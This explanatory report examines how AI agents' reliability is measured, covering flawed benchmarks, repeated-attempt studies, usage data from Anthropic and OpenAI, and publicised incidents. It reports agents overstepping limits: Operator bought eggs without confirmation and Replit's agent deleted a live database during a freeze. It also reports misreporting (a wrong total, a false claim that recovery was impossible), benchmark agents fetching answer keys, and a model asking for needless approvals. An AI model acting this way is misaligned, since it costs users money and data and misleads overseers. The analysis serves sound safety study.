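The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and three other researchers had found errors in the rest. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details or required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and some tasks had dates in the past, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned test. On all 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 at its very high reasoning setting scored 51.6 percent for accuracy and 0.65 for predictability (Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*), well below its scores on the clean tasks. A wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. It can also make the agent look more consistent, because every run of an impossible task fails.

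GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could find the answers. The folder with each task's files also contained the correct answer, and many agents went straight to copies of the benchmark online. The team blocked access to both before producing the final results.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 agents. It had no scores for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so its findings only cover models up to May 2026.

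### Checking the records an agent leaves behind

Microsoft has tested some newer models with its own benchmark. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a customer asks a travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. The conversation looks successful, and the customer discovers the failure at check-in.

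Like τ-bench, ThinkingBox simulates the customer and scores each attempt by the final state of the database. In the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right code. An attempt fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. In 30 tasks, a judge also checks the final message, for example to see whether it warns that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

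Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

| Model | Average attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average success rate but differ greatly in reliability. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time and succeeded on about 36 percent of attempts at the others. GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks every time, failed 45 every time, and succeeded on about 61 percent of attempts at the remaining 334. A company that tests an agent first and hands over only the tasks it always completes could give Opus 5 almost twice as many. The company would still need some caution, because an agent that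 succeeds at a task 97 percent of the time has a better than even chance of passing it 20 times in a row.

These results also qualify the Princeton finding that consistency has hardly improved. The averages and published margins of error imply an outcome consistency of about 0.85 for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5.4. However, GPT-6 Astra was less accurate than the older GPT-5.4, averaging 58.3 percent, seven points lower.

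Li and colleagues report that many failed attempts ended normally after valid calls that changed the database, so a test that checked only the calls or the closing message would have missed them. They also sorted the failures by the main problem visible in each log, which may not have been the cause. On average across 14 models, 80 percent of failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover, sometimes because it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10 percent, a successful call made the wrong change. In 7 percent, the response to the user was incomplete or contradictory, and in 3 percent the agent never attempted the change.

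The 80 percent is compatible with the results of Rabanser and colleagues, whose agents coped well with faults. The faults in that study were temporary, so repeating the call could fix them. Repeating the call doesn't help when a lookup fails because the agent has the wrong booking number, or when a tool rejects a change because the ticket is in the wrong state. The agent then has to work out what is wrong, which GPT-4o failed to do with Yusuf's thermostat.

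### Rare and expensive errors

Even a check of the final database counts every failure equally. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refunds. The first fails 100 times, and each failure costs $5 of an employee's time, or $500 in total. The second fails 20 times. Nineteen of those failures also cost $5 each, but the other sends $10,000 to the wrong person. The second agent is more accurate, at 98 percent compared with 90 percent, but its failures cost about 20 times as much in total.

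The Princeton safety score takes severity into account, but only roughly:

```
safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations
```

Severity is 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent scores 0.99 if it has a high violation on 1 percent of tasks or a low violation on 4 percent. Since a high violation counts only four times as much as a low one, the score can't reflect an error that costs thousands of times more. In the airline tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, where the amount matters a great deal.

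Small tests are also unlikely to catch rare errors. Five runs on each of the 26 airline tasks give 130 runs per agent. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 12 percent chance of seeing one in those 130. ThinkingBox's 10,140 runs per model would contain about ten such mistakes. But they would lower the average by only a tenth of a percentage point, far less than its margin of error, so someone has to look for them separately. Aviation regulators in the United States, by comparison, aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

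Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability requires a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. If a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the affected parts need retesting. They also want failure reports to include the total number of tasks or tool calls, because ten wrong refunds in a thousand cases is a much higher failure rate than ten in a million.

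## Records from systems in use

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of attempts, and for agents in daily use, the companies that run them have that number. The usage data they publish can cover millions of tool calls, but it seldom shows whether the work was done correctly. A company can also split its traffic at random between two models to see how they differ on real requests in its own system. Incident reports describe single failures, often in enough detail to find the step that went wrong, but they don't give a failure rate.

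### How long agents run, and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Anthropic could follow the sessions from start to finish but had to examine the API calls one at a time.

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the model starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

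Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than they get in practice. One of its reasons is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that something besides new models contributed, such as users' growing trust, but a long turn isn't necessarily a successful one. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the staff may have become better at choosing and describing them.

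Users with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users. The two trends are compatible because a user who approves every call can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so a rising interruption rate is not a sign that the agent is getting worse.

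Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or overdoing it | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could manage the rest alone | 7% |
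| To ask for login details or other access | 12% | They preferred to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get a go-ahead before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Users interrupt to give context or corrections in roughly 2 to 3 percent of turns. This is a poor estimate of the error rate, because the user may have left the context out of the original request, and an error found the next day isn't counted.

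On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. BFCL's multi-turn scoring does not reward asking for clarification. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may not be asking at the right moments, and the data do not show how often it guessed when it should have asked.

Only 0.8 percent of the API calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The share could well be higher outside programming, which accounts for nearly half of the calls and where people can undo most changes to a file. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of calls, but Claude made both judgments, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower on complex tasks, where more could go wrong (67 percent of calls),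 than on the simplest ones (87 percent).

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has gone a step further and estimated how often agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. The figures appeared on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

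| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If the failure rate were constant, as in Ord's model, a 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks would mean about 21 percent (0.46²) on tasks twice as long. The actual figure is 35 percent. One likely reason is that researchers may delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to complete it.

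Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A change in what people delegate can therefore change the average considerably. The same agents would average about 30 percent if one task in ten were monitoring and the rest were writing serving code, but about 47 percent if four in ten were monitoring. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the doubling since March probably reflects both better agents and better choices about what to delegate.

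An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, explains how the company measured success at the time. An agent classified the outcome of each session, and OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes from the success rate. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, this method gives a rate of 57 percent, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so this problem may affect them less.

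The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore finish much more work when a researcher steps in as needed than they do unaided. But stepping in gets harder as people run more agents at once. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

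*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Among individual users outside OpenAI, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This figure doesn't measure whether Codex completed those requests.

### The same query 254 times

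Usage data can't easily separate a model's habits from those of its users, because people choose which model to use and for what. A randomized comparison on live traffic avoids this problem. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes one that the software company Funnel ran on Reef, its internal agent for questions about company data. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2, an open model, or Claude Opus 4.8, and kept the same model for any follow-up work.

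| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per model call | 7.8 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Average tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |
| Total time per task | 14% longer | – |

GLM responded more than twice as fast as Opus but took longer to finish. The time its extra tool calls took to run could explain this. If each tool call required one model call, GLM would have spent about two and a half minutes per task waiting for model responses, and Opus over three. But if a typical query ran for 12 seconds, GLM's eight extra calls would be enough to make it about 14 percent slower overall.

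In two runs, GLM executed the same successful database query 113 and 254 times. In one case, it was trying to get more data from a tool that returned only a 20-row preview. Running the query again could not produce a 21st row, but each call succeeded, so no error message told the model to try something else. A clearer result might have. In this invented example, the second version tells the model why repeating the call is useless:

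```
unclear:  20 rows returned
clear:    first 20 of 4,812 rows (preview only;
          the same query will return the same 20 rows)
```

The model chose badly here, since the earlier identical results were in its context and it could have compared them. But the harness had no limit on repeated calls, so the model made the same mistake 254 times. Such a limit is easy to write. The harness compares each new call with the earlier ones and, after a few identical calls with identical results, returns a warning instead of running the query. The limit needs exceptions for calls that are meant to repeat, such as checking whether a long job has finished.

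Funnel also found that some of its agent's saved instructions named database tables and fields that didn't exist, and that some tool descriptions were ambiguous. Opus 4.8 worked around most of these problems. Since both models faced the same faults, the random assignment supports the conclusion that GLM coped less well with this harness. It doesn't show that GLM would make more calls in a harness with clear previews and correct instructions.

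The numbers are also hard to interpret because armincat doesn't say how many tasks there were. If there were 100 GLM tasks, the two runaway queries would add almost four calls to the average, nearly half of the gap, but with 1,000 tasks they would hardly change it. The article also doesn't report how often either model's answers were right, so GLM's extra calls may sometimes have been useful. Funnel still uses a GLM model, now GLM-5.3.

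### A $31 carton of eggs

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks and types in its own web browser. In early 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered.

Operator needed to log in to grocery services, so Fowler gave it access, including to the credit cards he had saved there. On one site it found eggs for $5.99 but also a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead it moved to Instacart, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, he got a purchase alert on his phone. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. It then reported the total as $19.68.

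Two of these errors were factual. The eggs weren't the cheapest, and the reported total was wrong, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees. Operator had made a similar mistake with Fowler's internet bill, when it missed a minus sign and read a saving of $13 a month as the price. That mistake cost him nothing because he checked the page before anyone changed the plan. The eggs cost him money because Operator pressed the purchase button when he had asked only for a search.

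Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short of its safeguards. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI had also trained Operator to hand control to the user when a task required payment details. That safeguard was probably never triggered, since the card was already on file. Both safeguards depended at least partly on the model recognizing when it should stop. A shop account with no saved card would have prevented the purchase whatever the model decided.

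OpenAI responded with stricter confirmation requirements. Its later agent mode in ChatGPT also asks for permission before making a purchase, according to AARP, an American organization for older people.

### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit runs a service in which an agent writes and operates software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. His posts and screenshots are the main record of what happened:

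1. Lemkin declared a freeze, which meant that the agent was to change nothing. A file of standing instructions also told it to make no changes without explicit permission.
2. The agent found that the database appeared to be empty.
3. It ran `npm run db:push` without asking, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. A script with this name typically changes a database's structure to match the code.
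4. The live data was gone. It covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.
5. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway, and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

An empty result can mean that the data is missing, that the query is wrong, or that the query went to the wrong place. Another lookup could have helped to tell these apart at no risk. Instead, the agent ran a command that changed the database, which did the damage. In a separate failure, it presented a guess about recovery as a fact when it could have tried the rollback function.

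The harness was also at fault because it gave Replit's agent direct access to the live database. SaaStr wrote that it had never expected the preview and live versions of the app to share a database. The freeze was only text in the model's context. Lemkin repeated it, eleven times in capital letters by his count, but repeating it could not block the deletion the way withholding database permission would have. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, which protects live data even if the model ignores its instructions. He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

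Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when it saw the empty database. This is weak evidence about the cause. The agent wrote it afterward in answer to Lemkin's questions, and a model can produce a plausible account of its actions without any record of why it took them, much as the early version of o3 claimed to have run code. According to TechTarget, Masad attributed some of the trouble to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documentation. That could explain the false claim about rollback, but not why the agent ignored the freeze.

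Neither incident involved an attacker, but text returned by a tool may also contain instructions that someone planted for the model to follow.

### Faults that makers warn about

Developer guides are another source of evidence, because a company has little reason to publish a workaround for a problem its customers don't have. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to a model released in November 2026, describes several faults in long tasks:

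- The model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout.
- It may ask for approvals it doesn't need or hold back routine work.
- It may start more subagents (helper agents) than the task requires.
- When programming, it may repeat existing code instead of merging it, or report a nearby problem without fixing it.

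GPT-4 already stopped early in *m&m's*, as did GPT-4o in τ-bench. Fable 5.2 still does, more often at low and medium effort, the settings that make the model think less. The guide gives no frequencies, so it does not show whether the fault is as common as it was two years earlier.

Anthropic suggests reducing early stopping by telling the model in the system prompt to be persistent. This needs care because Operator and Replit's agent acted when they should have stopped, and Liu and Han's instruction to act without asking made GPT-5.4 more prone to the same error. A developer who adds such a prompt should therefore also check how often the agent now acts without permission.

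The guide also tells developers to review prompts and harnesses written for earlier models, and to retest effort settings rather than carry them over. Funnel's experience supports this advice. Flawed instructions that one model can work around may send another into a loop, and the developer may not notice the flaw until the model changes.

### What gets reported

Fowler noticed the eggs because his credit card company sent an alert, and Lemkin noticed the deletion because his data was gone. Both had large audiences. A customer who finds that a hotel never received a request, as in ThinkingBox's example, is much less likely to write about it and may not learn that an agent was responsible. Publicly reported incidents therefore overrepresent sudden, visible losses compared with small errors in records that nobody checks. Companies also have reasons not to publish their own failures.

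Collections of incidents have the same bias and can introduce errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin had recovered the data, so anyone using such entries to count severe incidents would misjudge this one.

Usage data doesn't depend on a victim coming forward, but it has gaps too. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out groups of similar API actions that involve too few customers or calls, so an unusual and dangerous use by one company would not appear as its own group. Anthropic also can't always tell real actions from tests. Several of the riskiest groups, including some that look like theft of access keys, seem to be security exercises. An agent that appears to act alone may also have a person checking its work in software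 that Anthropic can't observe.
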